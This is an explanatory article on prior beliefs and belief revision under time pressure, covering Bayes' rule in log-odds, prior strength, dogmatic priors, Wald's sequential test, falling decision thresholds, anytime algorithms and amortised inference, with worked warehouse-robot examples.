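# Prior beliefs and belief revision when an AI system has little time to decide

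## What are priors and belief revision, and what does a time limit change?

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent gives to the possibilities before it sees the evidence at hand, and the posterior is the set it holds after taking that evidence into account. Belief revision is any change of belief in response to evidence, whatever procedure produces it. An agent, whether a person, a firm or a computer program, often has to act before the evidence is complete or before it has finished working out what the evidence means. In those cases, its action depends heavily on its prior.

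The standard account of how beliefs ought to change is Bayesian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two core norms. Probabilism requires degrees of belief to follow the rules of probability, so none can be negative and they must sum to 1 over a full set of mutually exclusive possibilities. Conditionalization requires an agent that learns a fact to adopt the probabilities it had previously assigned on the supposition that the fact was true. Neither norm accounts for the time needed to calculate these probabilities.

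### Bayes' rule and log-odds

Bayes' rule puts conditionalization into a formula. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E).

Suppose a warehouse robot has to decide whether the aisle around the corner is blocked. In this warehouse, one aisle in a hundred is blocked. That frequency is the base rate, and the robot's prior matches it. The robot's sensor gives a warning in 90% of blocked aisles and in 9% of clear ones. Out of 10,000 aisles, 100 are blocked and produce 90 warnings, while the 9,900 clear ones produce 891. So after one warning, the probability that the aisle is blocked is 90/981, or about 9%. The probability is this low because there are so many clear aisles that they produce most of the warnings. People who look only at the sensor's 90% tend to find 9% too low.

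The same update is easier to follow in odds. The odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1 − p), and Bayes' rule becomes a multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E given H) / P(E given not-H).

The robot starts at odds of 1 to 99 that the aisle is blocked. A warning is ten times as likely when the aisle is blocked as when it is clear, so the first warning multiplies the odds by ten, to 10 to 99. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. In base 10, the robot starts at log-odds of about −2, and each warning adds 1. A second warning brings the log-odds to about 0 (even odds), and a third to about +1, a probability of 91%.

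Adding up pieces of evidence is valid only if they are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, as Good explains in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*. Three warnings caused by the same smear on the lens, for example, should count as roughly one.

The statistician I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre of the Second World War, where Turing's team did these calculations by hand. Good calls the logarithm of the multiplier the weight of evidence. Turing named its base-10 unit the ban, so one warning in the warehouse is worth one ban. A tenth of a ban, the deciban, multiplies the odds by about 5/4. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good estimates that this is about the smallest difference human judgment can perceive. He also recalls that his colleagues recorded scores to a tenth of a deciban until he proposed rounding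 to the nearest half-deciban. Rounding lost little accuracy and saved time, writing and eyestrain.

Evidence is often much weaker than the robot's warnings. Good considers a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one time in three. A six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, and any other throw multiplies them by 4/5. If the die is fair, the average throw moves the log-odds toward the truth by only about 0.3 decibans, because an occasional six cancels several other throws. Starting from even odds, it takes roughly 33 throws on average to reach ten to one in favor of the fair die. An agent with time for only five throws learns very little on average, even if it calculates perfectly.

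### How strong a prior is

A prior has a location (what it predicts) and a strength (how hard it is to move), which are easy to confuse. For example, people usually describe beliefs about a coin's unknown chance of heads with a Beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which behaves as if the agent had already seen *a* heads and *b* tails. *A normative inference approach for optimal sample sizes in decisions from experience* calls these "virtual prior observations". The prior's location is the mean of the distribution, *a*/(*a* + *b*), and its strength is the total, *a* + *b*. Statisticians who plan clinical studies call that total the effective sample size. *Bayesian Power‐Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* uses three priors that have different means (0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) but the same effective sample size of exactly two observations.

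Updating is then just counting. Write m for the prior's strength and p for its mean. After n new tosses with h heads, the new mean is

(m × p + h) / (m + n).

This is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed share of heads, with a weight of m/(m + n) on the prior mean. When the number of new tosses, n, equals the prior strength, m, the prior and the new data count equally. With m = 2 and p = 0.5, the formula becomes (h + 1)/(n + 2), the rule of succession that Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century.

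Here is what the formula gives for three priors that all expect a fair coin, when the coin actually lands heads 80% of the time:

| Prior | Worth in tosses | Mean after 8 heads in 10 | Tosses needed to bring the mean to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 0.750 | 10 |
| Beta(50, 50) | 100 | 0.527 | 500 |
| Beta(5000, 5000) | 10,000 | 0.500 | 50,000 |

Before the first toss, all three agents give the same forecast, so you couldn't tell them apart by asking only for their best guess. The difference between them matters a great deal if the coin is bent and time is short.

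### Dogmatic priors

Evidence cannot change a prior of exactly 0 or 1. If an agent gives a claim a probability of 0, its odds are 0, and multiplying them by any number leaves them at 0. A probability of 1 is stuck too, because the claim's negation has a probability of 0. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* points out that the log-odds scale has no endpoints. Probabilities of 0 and 1 are infinitely far away on that scale, so no finite amount of evidence can move an agent to or from them. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised keeping 0 and 1 for matters of logic. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. An agent also breaks the rule if its list of hypotheses omits the true explanation (a misspecified model), because leaving an explanation out has the same effect as giving it a probability of 0.

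A prior can meet Lindley's standard and still be too extreme for the evidence available before a deadline to change the decision. Say the robot stops only if a blocked aisle is at least as likely as a clear one, and it has time for three sensor readings before the corner. With its prior of one in a hundred, three warnings are more than enough to make it stop. With a prior of one in a million, it starts at log-odds of −6, and three warnings bring it to −3, a probability of about 0.1%. It therefore drives on, as it would have without the readings.

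Here, a dogmatic prior is one that no evidence the agent will meet can shift enough to change what it does. In log-odds, this means that the prior plus the most evidence the agent could collect before the deadline falls short of the level at which its action would change. Whether a prior is dogmatic therefore depends on the agent's situation as well as the prior itself. If the robot has time for only one reading, even the one-in-a-hundred prior is dogmatic, because one warning raises it only to 9%. The same prior is open to evidence again if stopping does so little harm that the robot should stop at a 5% risk.

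A dogmatic prior can be reasonable. If only one aisle in a million is blocked, nearly every run of three warnings is a false alarm, and ignoring the sensor is the right policy. But if the prior is wrong, nothing the agent observes before it must act will change what it does.

### Strong, simple and overconfident

"Overconfident" is sometimes used as if it meant "strong" or "simple". It needs its own definition, which starts from calibration. An agent is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of cases in which it is right: of all the claims it holds at 90%, about nine in ten turn out true. Overconfidence is more certainty than the agent's evidence and accuracy warrant. If only seven in ten of those claims are true, the agent is overconfident at that level. (Calibration alone is a modest achievement. A robot that says "1%" at every corner and never consults its sensor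 is calibrated across the warehouse as a whole, and it will still hit things.)

The stronger a prior belief is, the less new data move it. The Beta(5000, 5000) prior is very strong, but it accurately reflects the experience of someone who has watched 10,000 tosses of coins from the same mint. The same prior would be overconfident for someone who has seen only two tosses, because most of its virtual observations never happened.

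A belief's simplicity depends on how much an agent must store and compute to use it. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(5000, 5000) are equally simple priors for a coin's bias, since each is stored as two numbers, but a handful of tosses can change the first substantially and will barely change the second. Complex models can also be overconfident, because a model with thousands of adjustable parts can fit a few chance patterns in its data and assign 99% probability to the result.

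An overconfident prior can also be weak. Beta(1.8, 0.2) expects heads nine times in ten, which is far too sure if the coins in circulation are mostly fair. But it carries only as much weight as two tosses, so five heads in the next ten bring its mean down to 0.57. The error does little harm to an agent that can watch those ten tosses before betting, but an agent that has to bet on the first toss bets with the full error.

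### Why time matters even to a perfect reasoner

Deadlines affect even an agent that makes no errors. Good notes a theorem of Turing's that the expected weight of evidence in favour of a true hypothesis is never negative. It follows that looking at new evidence can never be wrong in expectation, but Good attaches the condition "if the cost of doing so be ignored". An agent with a deadline cannot ignore the time it spends looking.

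Revising beliefs takes time partly because of the arithmetic. The calculation is easy with one hypothesis and one sensor, but realistic problems involve many uncertain facts that bear on one another. Researchers draw these as belief networks, diagrams in which each node is an uncertain fact and each arrow a dependence. A network of 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible combinations, and one of 60 has about a billion billion. Some methods avoid listing them all when the network has a convenient shape. But in 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in arbitrary belief networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* explains that the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the network when its structure is unrestricted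 and any of its nodes may serve as evidence. Many networks are much easier, so the theorem doesn't show that a given robot will be too slow. It does mean that, barring a major surprise in computer science, no general method is always both exact and quick. Approximation doesn't fully avoid the problem, since CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* lists a 1993 proof by Paul Dagum and Michael Luby that approximate inference is NP-hard too.

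Delay also has disadvantages. Eric Horvitz, in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), split the value of an inference into what it adds to the agent's knowledge of the problem and what is lost through the time and trouble it takes. A doctor in intensive care may gain from a more accurate diagnosis but lose more by waiting for it. Horvitz concluded that under time pressure a rough method can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis, even when the agent knows the method is suboptimal. The agent needs to track the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the decision from further thought minus the loss from the time it takes.

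The world can also change while an agent is computing. The time between an agent's observation and its response is its latency, and a posterior computed from an old observation describes the world as it was then. Suppose the aisle has a 10% chance each second of switching between blocked and clear, and the robot spends two seconds reaching 99% confidence that it was clear when the sensor fired. The robot should now be only about 81% confident that the aisle is clear. If it acts on the 99%, it is overconfident, even though its calculation was correct.

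### Simon, Good and the price of thinking

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) traces the idea that computation uses resources back at least to Good and the economist Herbert Simon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Good observed in 1952 that following the rules of rational behaviour takes time and effort, which real agents have an interest in limiting. He later distinguished ordinary rationality from "Type 2" rationality, which takes into account the time and effort spent on deliberation.

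In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wanted a theory of choice that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. Using chess as an example, he estimated that eight moves by each player from a middle-game position allow about 10^24 legal continuations. By looking only for a line that led to a clearly won position, and checking the replies to it, he reduced the number to examine in two test positions to fewer than 100. A player who works this way doesn't need to assign a number to the time and effort of searching further. Simon considered this an advantage. It also distinguishes his approach from Good's, which keeps the ordinary calculation of expected benefit but counts thinking time against it.

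The effort of thinking is hard to account for because standard probability theory assumes that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 that a person made to bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He suspected that allowing for such costs would lead to paradox, though he could not prove it. Halpern and colleagues deal with a similar case by letting the agent be uncertain about its own calculations. Their agent can say whether a number is prime, gaining $1,000 if right and losing $1,000 if wrong, or pass and collect $1. The number itself contains all the evidence, but many agents would still pass on a large one. The model allows this to be rational because the agent chooses between procedures that differ in running time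 as well as accuracy.

That kind of agent needs priors about the world and about how much its own further thinking is likely to help. It relies on them more when it has less time. If the robot could make ten useful observations a second, a prior equivalent to 100 observations would carry 91% of the weight in its estimate after one second, half after ten, and 14% after a minute. A shorter deadline gives the prior more weight because the robot has less evidence to combine with it, even though the prior is no better founded. But the robot can do some of the thinking earlier, when delay does little harm, by forming a fast prior. This is a prior, rule or trained response that lets an agent act with little or no further computation. Any error in the earlier thinking will still be there when the robot reaches the corner.

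## When should an agent stop weighing evidence and act?

An agent that gathers evidence piece by piece must choose after each piece whether to act or wait for more. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard rule for this choice, the sequential probability ratio test, during the Second World War. A conventional test fixes the number of observations in advance, but Wald's test ends early when the evidence is clear and continues longer when it is mixed.

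### Wald's test

The test applies when an agent has two hypotheses and knows how probable each signal is under either of them. In log-odds, it runs as follows:

1. Start at the log-odds of the prior.
2. After each signal, add its weight of evidence (the logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the odds).
3. If the total has reached the upper threshold, act as if the claim is true. If it has reached the lower threshold, act as if the claim is false. Otherwise, take another signal.

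A prior that favours the claim moves the starting point closer to the upper threshold and further from the lower one. This is its only effect, so each signal counts as much as it would from an even start.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved Wald's conjecture that no other test does better on average. Among all tests whose error rates are no higher, the sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest observations on average, both when the claim is true and when it is false. The MIT course notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) call this result unexpectedly strong, because one might have expected some other test to need fewer observations in one case by needing more in the other.

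However, the theorem covers only two exact hypotheses and independent signals of known, constant reliability. It concerns the average length of a run, and a single run can be long enough to pass an agent's deadline. It also takes the error rates as given, so an agent can't use it to decide how many mistakes to tolerate.

### An example with a 70% sensor

Suppose the warehouse robot now has a cheaper sensor, which reports "blocked" or "clear" and is right 70% of the time whether the aisle is blocked or clear. The robot drives on once it is 95% sure that the aisle is clear and turns back once it is 95% sure that the aisle is blocked. Each "clear" report multiplies the odds that the aisle is clear by 7/3, and each "blocked" report divides them by 7/3. Opposite reports therefore cancel, and only the difference between the number of "clear" and "blocked" reports matters.

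Starting from an even prior, the robot reaches 92.7% after a net three reports and 96.7% after a net four, so it needs a net four to pass its 95% threshold. This takes 9.3 reports on average, and the robot is wrong in 3.3% of cases. (The error rate is below the permitted 5% because the last report takes the robot past its threshold, which the MIT notes call overshoot.) A robot that fixed the number of reports in advance and went with the majority would need 19 to be as accurate. The number of reports varies widely between runs. A quarter of runs end after four reports, and about one in twenty is still going after 20.

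Now give the robot a prior of 0.9 that the aisle is clear. A single "clear" report raises the odds from 9 to 1 to 21 to 1, or 95.5%, and the robot drives on. To turn back, it needs a net seven "blocked" reports, since six leave it just short at 94.7%. How well this works depends on the warehouse:

| Prior that the aisle is clear | Share of aisles that are clear | Average number of reports | Errors |
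|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | any | 9.3 | 3.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 4.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 21% |

The numbers come from a formula for random walks, because the robot's net count steps up or down by one until it reaches a boundary. Write r for 7/3, *a* for the net reports the robot needs in favour of a claim, and *b* for the net reports it needs against. Any sequence of reports that ends at *b* against is r^*b* times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, and any sequence that ends at *a* in favour is r^*a* times as likely if the claim is true. That gives two equations for the two error rates, and solving them gives

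chance of rejecting a true claim = (r^*a* − 1) / (r^(*a*+*b*) − 1),

chance of accepting a false claim = (r^*b* − 1) / (r^(*a*+*b*) − 1).

By Wald's identity, the average final count equals the average step times the average number of reports in a run. Each report moves the count toward the truth by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. With *a* and *b* both 4, the error rate is 28.6/877.6, or 3.3%. The average final count is therefore 4 × 0.967 − 4 × 0.033 = 3.74, and dividing by 0.4 gives an average run of 9.3 reports.

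With *a* = 1 and *b* = 7, the robot takes 2.5 reports on average in a clear aisle and almost never errs (0.15%). In a blocked aisle it takes 8.9 reports and drives on 43% of the time. If nine aisles in ten are clear, the overall averages are 3.1 reports and a 4.4% error rate. So an accurate prior cuts the waiting by two thirds and adds about one mistake per hundred aisles, although nearly all the mistakes happen in blocked aisles.

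If the operator moves the robot to a warehouse where half the aisles are blocked, the same prior still saves time, but its error rate is more than six times that of the even prior. The robot can't detect this from its own calculation. When it drives on, it is 95.5% confident that the aisle is clear, yet only 70% of those aisles are, because its only evidence is one net report of "clear" from a sensor that is 70% accurate.

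### Where the threshold comes from

The 95% in the example was arbitrary. A threshold should reflect the harm from a mistake compared with the harm from waiting for another signal, and the formulas above are enough to find it for the robot with the even prior. Suppose both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If a mistake is less harmful than the delay from five reports, the robot should pick at random without looking. A net three is best when the harm is equivalent to the delay from 36 to 73 reports, and a net four when it is equivalent to the delay from 73 to 152. Doubling the harm from a mistake adds only about one step to the threshold, because each further step more than halves the error rate.

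The time an agent has already spent shouldn't affect whether it keeps observing. The MIT notes point out that an agent on a long run can't recover that time whatever it does next, so another observation may still be worth making. The robot in an unlucky run of mixed reports is in exactly the position it started in, and it should keep observing. This advice assumes that the robot has unlimited time and knows how reliable its sensor is. If either assumption fails, the best threshold for acting falls as time passes.

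### Why the threshold should fall

*Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) notes that a deadline lowers the threshold even if each signal takes no more time or effort to gather than before. Suppose the robot started from an even prior, is now three "clear" reports ahead, and has time for three more. Even if all three say "blocked", they will only bring it back to even odds, so nothing it can still observe would give it a reason to turn back. It should therefore act at once, with 92.7% confidence in "clear". With time for two more reports, it should act when two ahead (84.5%), and with time for one, when one ahead (70%). In each case, its belief reasonably works like a dogmatic prior for the time that remains. A robot that held out for 95% would still be undecided at a ten-report deadline 28% of the time.

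Not knowing how hard the problem is has a similar effect, even without a deadline. In *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) compare two agents who choose between two options and lose a fixed amount of utility for each unit of time they deliberate. The agents differ only in their priors. One knows how much better the better option is, but not which option that is. Its best policy is Wald's, with a constant threshold. The other doesn't know the size of the difference either, and it should stop once its estimate of the difference exceeds a threshold that falls steadily toward zero.

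If both agents have watched for a long time and their evidence is still evenly balanced, the agent that is sure one option is much better has to treat the balance as bad luck and in effect start again. The agent that is unsure how much the options differ can conclude that they are probably about equally good, so picking the wrong one makes little difference and more watching is a waste of time. Each new observation also changes its estimate less, because the estimate is already based on so many.

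There is no known exact formula for the falling threshold, but the 2015 paper gives a close approximation:

threshold ≈ v² / (2*c*α²),

where v is the variance that remains in the agent's belief about each option, *c* is the cost per unit of time and α² measures the noise in the signals. Halving the remaining variance cuts the threshold to a quarter. The prior matters here because it sets the variance at the start. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of two houses and two lunches that differ in value by the same amount. People should spend longer on the houses, because they expect houses to vary more.

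The model also explains why slower choices are less accurate in many laboratory experiments, even though people who take longer have seen more evidence. People stop early when the evidence happens to be strong, which is more common in easy problems, so the late decisions are mostly the hard ones. Fudenberg and colleagues report that the pattern reverses when experimenters reward speed. The model's prediction also holds only on average, and only if the agent's prior is correct.

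Fudenberg and colleagues prove that almost any threshold, rising or falling, is optimal for some pattern of time costs. A falling threshold in someone's behaviour therefore doesn't, by itself, show that they are trading time against accuracy well. To judge whether an agent stops at the right moment, we need to know what its time is worth, independently of how it behaves.

### Why the prior should count for more in a slow decision

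In Wald's test, the prior moves the agent's starting point toward one option by a fixed amount. This is correct when the agent knows how reliable its signals are. When it doesn't, it can infer something about their reliability from how long it has already spent deciding. Hanks, Mazurek and colleagues (2011) argue in *Elapsed Decision Time Affects the Weighting of Prior Probability* that the brain uses this information.

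Someone draws two red balls in a row from an urn that is either mostly red or mostly white. If the mixtures are 90:10 and 10:90, the draws favour the mostly red urn by 81 to 1. If they are 55:45 and 45:55, the same draws favour it by only about 1.5 to 1. A prior of 4 to 1 against the mostly red urn would not change the conclusion in the first case but would reverse it in the second. A person who doesn't know the mixtures can't tell how strong the evidence from two red balls is. But strong evidence usually leads to a quick decision, so if the decision is taking a long time, the evidence is probably weak. A given tally of evidence should therefore count for less as time passes. The log-odds of the prior stay the same, so the prior should count for more relative to the tally.

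Hanks and colleagues tested this on two people and four rhesus monkeys. The subjects watched a cloud of moving dots and, whenever they were ready, reported its overall direction with an eye movement. The share of dots moving together varied randomly from trial to trial, between 0% and 51.2%, so the subjects couldn't know beforehand how good the evidence would be. In some blocks of trials the two directions were equally common, and in others one direction was correct 80% of the time.

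The researchers used the even blocks to measure how accurate each subject's decisions were at each moment, and derived from that how far the prior ought to push the subject toward the favoured answer:

push = distance to the threshold × (log-odds of the prior) / (log-odds that a decision made at that moment is correct).

An 80:20 prior covers 47% of the distance to a decision at a moment when decisions are 95% accurate, and 63% when they are 90% accurate. If accuracy on slow decisions falls to 80%, the prior covers the whole distance, and the subject should go with the base rate.

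This growing push fitted the choices and reaction times much better than a fixed head start, with the same number of adjustable parameters. The data supported it by a factor of more than 100 million for each person and more than a million for the monkeys. It also fitted better when the researchers let the thresholds fall over time in both models, so a general sense of urgency doesn't explain the result.

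Hanks and colleagues then asked the two people to work faster. Faster decisions rest on less evidence, so the prior should have more influence, and it did. The amount of coherent motion needed to cancel the bias rose from 5.1% to 10.8% of the dots in one person and from 4.1% to 8.3% in the other. The researchers then took the model they had fitted to the slower sessions and adjusted only its threshold, to match the fast trials with an even prior. Its predictions for the fast 80:20 trials accounted for about 80% of the variation. They also recorded from 52 neurons in two of the monkeys, in an area where activity builds up as a decision forms. Activity built up faster when the prior favoured the answer linked to the neuron.

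Six subjects and one task are a weak basis for claims about brains in general. Diaz, Pisauro and colleagues (2024) provide some later support from human subjects in *Prior probability biases perceptual choices by modulating the accumulation rate*. They combined brain recordings with a model of this kind and found that the prior changed the speed at which evidence built up, not the starting point. The argument from probability doesn't depend on how brains work, but it applies only where reliability varies from case to case and slow decisions are the ones with weak evidence. If a decision is slow because the processor is busy, the delay is unrelated to the strength of the evidence, and giving the prior extra weight would be a mistake.

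An agent can also start acting on less evidence if it can still change course afterwards. In *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues had four people answer a similar task by moving a handle toward a target. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved, yet the participants changed their answer or their stated confidence in mid-movement on 2.0% to 8.8% of trials. The last 400 milliseconds or so of what they had seen came too late to affect the first choice, but their brains were still processing it. In three of the four people, changes of answer clearly corrected more errors than they introduced.

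### Thinking as evidence with a price

An agent can treat its own calculations like sensor signals, because each takes time and may or may not change what the agent does. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built a theory of reasoning on this idea. In their theory, a computation is an action like any other, and an agent should carry it out only if the value of computation is positive.

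Suppose a robot can take route A, which needs 60 seconds, or route B, which is equally likely to need 56 or 76. B is slower on average, so without further thought the robot takes A. Working out B's true time has a 50% chance of saving four seconds, so it saves two seconds on average. The robot should therefore do the calculation if it takes one second, but not if it takes three. If B were certain to need between 62 and 80 seconds, the calculation would save no time, however much it improved the robot's knowledge of B, because the robot would take A anyway.

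An agent can't feasibly estimate the value of every possible sequence of computations, so Russell and Wefald proposed judging each step as if the agent were going to act right after it. This takes little computation, but it can make an agent stop too soon. Suppose the robot with the 70% sensor starts from an even prior and gets one "clear" report. One more report can at worst bring it back to even odds, so under the one-step rule that report has no value and the robot should drive on at 70% confidence. But several more reports together can have value. If a mistake is as bad as waiting for 100 reports, the robot should wait until it has four more "clear" reports than contrary ones.

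Unlike ordinary evidence, help with a computation can be valuable even if it leaves every possible answer as probable as before. Halpern and colleagues illustrate this with a safe that contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000. Learning the number is worth $1 million, and the safe's combination is a string of 40 binary digits. Someone offers to reveal the first 20. By the usual calculation, this information is worth nothing, because it doesn't change the probability of any secret number. But it cuts the number of combinations left to try from about 1.1 trillion to about one million. At one try per second, trying them all would take 12 days instead of almost 35,000 years. The information has value only in a theory that accounts for the time and other resources that computing takes. Such a theory can also explain why people pay for faster computers or better algorithms, which tell them nothing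 new about the world.

### Methods that can stop at any time

Stopping early is only useful if there is an answer to act on. Many algorithms produce nothing until they finish. Horvitz, whose work on reasoning under time pressure came up earlier, objected in 1987 that computer scientists almost always measured how long a method takes to finish, when the practical question is how good an answer it can give in the time available. He set out three requirements for reasoning with limited resources:

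- **Value dominance:** there should be ranges of time over which more computation makes the result more valuable, even after subtracting the cost of the delay.
- **Value continuity:** a slightly shorter time should make the result only slightly worse, so that quality degrades gracefully.
- **Bounded optimality:** the system should choose, from the methods it actually has, the one with the highest expected value for the problem and the time at hand.

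Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy soon named such methods anytime algorithms. These algorithms produce a usable answer early and improve it until they are interrupted. Random simulation is a typical example, because an estimate from 100 samples is rough but usable, and one from 10,000 is better. If designers measure in advance how answer quality improves with time, the system can look up when further improvement will no longer be worth the delay.

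Horvitz applied this to a computer that decides on treatment for a patient with breathing trouble in intensive care. It can run a simulation that ends up precise, use a simplified model that improves quickly and then levels off, or apply a stored rule that is available almost at once and never gets better. His curves carried no numbers, but invented ones show how the best choice changes. Say the simulation takes 10 seconds and gives an answer worth 90 points, the simplified model takes two seconds and gives 60, and the rule gives 40 immediately. An answer loses a fixed percentage of its value for each second of delay:

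| Method | Value if 1% is lost per second | If 10% is lost | If 30% is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 81 | 31 | 3 |
| Simplified model | 59 | 49 | 29 |
| Stored rule | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The simulation is best while the patient is stable, the simplified model is best if the patient begins to run short of oxygen, and the stored rule is best if the blood pressure collapses. The rule is a fast prior in the sense used here. It is best in the emergency because the other methods' answers have lost so much of their value by the time they arrive, not because the rule has become more accurate.

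### Does deciding how long to think take too long?

Calculating the value of a computation is itself a computation, so an agent that had to justify every step of thought this way would need to justify each calculation with another and would never act. Horvitz says in a footnote that designers have to prevent this regress by limiting the higher-level reasoning, using limits found by experience or rule of thumb.

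Most of the work can be done before the agent faces a decision. In his intensive-care example, a physician had specified in advance how fast an answer loses value in each kind of emergency. Wald's thresholds can also be set in advance. Finding the right one means weighing the harm from mistakes against the burden of gathering signals, which may take hours, but using it takes only one addition and one comparison per signal. The falling threshold is harder to calculate because its exact form has no known formula, but a robot could store the approximation as a short table of times and thresholds.

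So the objection rules out an agent that optimises everything, including its own optimising, under time pressure, but not one that follows a stopping rule somebody chose in advance. Halpern and colleagues show that even in a very simple model, where reading each signal carries a small fixed penalty, a sensible agent ignores everything after a certain point, so early evidence counts for more than late evidence. How well such a rule works depends on how well its designer guessed the conditions. A threshold worked out for a 70% accurate sensor and minor mistakes will be wrong for a 55% accurate sensor and serious mistakes, and an agent with no time to recalculate will apply it anyway.

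## How should an agent with little time choose its prior?

An agent with a good stopping rule still needs a prior, and probability theory doesn't supply one. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes the usual Bayesian view that rationality requires coherent beliefs that change by conditionalization, but leaves the prior open. A prior expresses assumptions about the world that may help in some circumstances and hurt in others.

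An agent can spend months building a prior without delaying any decision, so we should weigh the time it takes to build the prior and the time it takes to use it separately against what the prior guarantees.

### Base rates learned in advance

The obvious prior for the warehouse robot is the share of past aisles that were blocked. The robot can look this number up almost instantly. As in the example with the 70% sensor, an accurate prior also saves a lot of waiting.

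An agent needs past cases to build its prior, and it needs many of them if the event is rare. If one aisle in a hundred is blocked, a robot has a 37% chance of passing 100 aisles without finding one blocked. A raw count would then give a prior of zero, which no evidence could change. Laplace's rule of succession would give 1/102 instead.

An agent can learn a base rate without being told whether its decisions were right. Zylberberg, Wolpert and Shadlen (2018), in *Counterfactual Reasoning Underlies the Learning of Priors in Decision Making*, had people judge the direction of moving dots in blocks of 15 to 42 trials. One direction was more common in some blocks, but the participants received neither the base rate nor any feedback. They still came to favour the more common direction, and their accuracy rose. The researchers concluded that after each decision people updated their estimate of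 the base rate using the confidence they would have had with a neutral prior. This keeps the old prior from being counted as new evidence, which would happen if a robot estimated how often aisles are blocked by counting every aisle it believed to be blocked.

### Amortised inference

Most decisions depend on many facts, and storing a separate base rate for every combination of them is impractical. With amortised inference, the agent stores a procedure instead. The agent or its designer trains a network on many example problems, and the network can then produce an answer to a new problem in a single pass. *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines* (Dasgupta, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who could work out each patient's diagnosis from scratch, but would waste effort whenever patients shared symptoms.

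Prior-data fitted networks are a recent version of the idea. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a possible state of the world from the prior.
2. Simulate the data that this state would produce.
3. Have the network assign probabilities to the possible states, given only the data.
4. Adjust the network so that it gives the true state a higher probability.

Nobody has to calculate a posterior at any point. Suppose the training set consists of simulated aisles, 1% of them blocked, with the sensor from the first example. About 9% of the warnings come from blocked aisles, so answering 9% after a warning scores best, which matches Bayes' rule. The network has learned both the base rate and the sensor's reliability, and it needs only one pass at the corner. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes the method as moving the work of learning from the moment of use to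 a one-time training phase. *Fitting Bayesian stable isotope mixing models in under a second* (2026) applies the method to models that estimate what animals eat.

The network is fast, but its output depends on its training set. If half the simulated aisles had been blocked, it would output 91% for the same warning. An operator who moves the robot to a warehouse with a different base rate has to retrain the network or provide another way for it to learn the new rate. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that existing methods usually take only the evidence as input, and proposes supplying the prior too, as a set of example datasets placed before the new one.

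Even in the right warehouse, a network of limited size can't be accurate on every problem. Training minimises the average error over the problems it contains, so common problems shape the network most. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A theory of learning to infer*, argue that human intuition works this way, which explains why people neglect base rates in some studies and new evidence in others. In their simulations, a network with only two hidden units (the intermediate nodes between input and output) underreacted to both base rates and new evidence, much as people do. With eight units, the problem nearly disappeared. When the researchers trained the small network mostly on cases with uninformative data, its answers were close to 50–50 even when the evidence was overwhelming.

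They also ran an experiment with 201 people, who had to guess which of two urns a ball came from. A wheel of fortune showed the prior probability of each urn, and the colours in the urns showed how much the ball revealed. For eight rounds of ten trials, one group had informative wheels and nearly uninformative balls, and the other group had the reverse. Both groups then faced the same test. The researchers estimated the weight each group gave to the two sources:

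log-odds of the answer = (weight on prior) × (log-odds of the prior) + (weight on evidence) × (weight of evidence).

Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1. The last column of the table shows the answer the estimated weights imply when the wheel favours the left urn by 4 to 1 and the ball favours the right urn by 4 to 1, so the correct answer is 50%.

| Who, and what was informative in training | Weight on prior | Weight on evidence | Implied belief in the left urn |
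|---|---|---|---|
| People, wheel | 0.88 | 0.70 | 56% |
| People, balls | 0.78 | 0.92 | 45% |
| Network, wheel | 0.80 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Network, balls | 0.29 | 0.71 | 36% |

People shifted in the predicted direction, but much less than the network did. This is unsurprising, since they could see the relevant numbers and had a lifetime of other experience. The experiment supports the claim that recent problems affect how people weigh evidence, but it gives weaker support to the claim that this kind of network explains the effect.

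Larger networks come much closer to the exact answer. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) compared such networks with a slow reference simulation and found that they generally matched it very well. The remaining errors were concentrated in situations rare in training, and part of the error persisted in larger models. Independently trained networks disagreed in these cases, and averaging their answers helped. Disagreement is a useful warning because the agent can measure it without knowing the truth, but the agent can't use it to detect a mistake that all the networks share.

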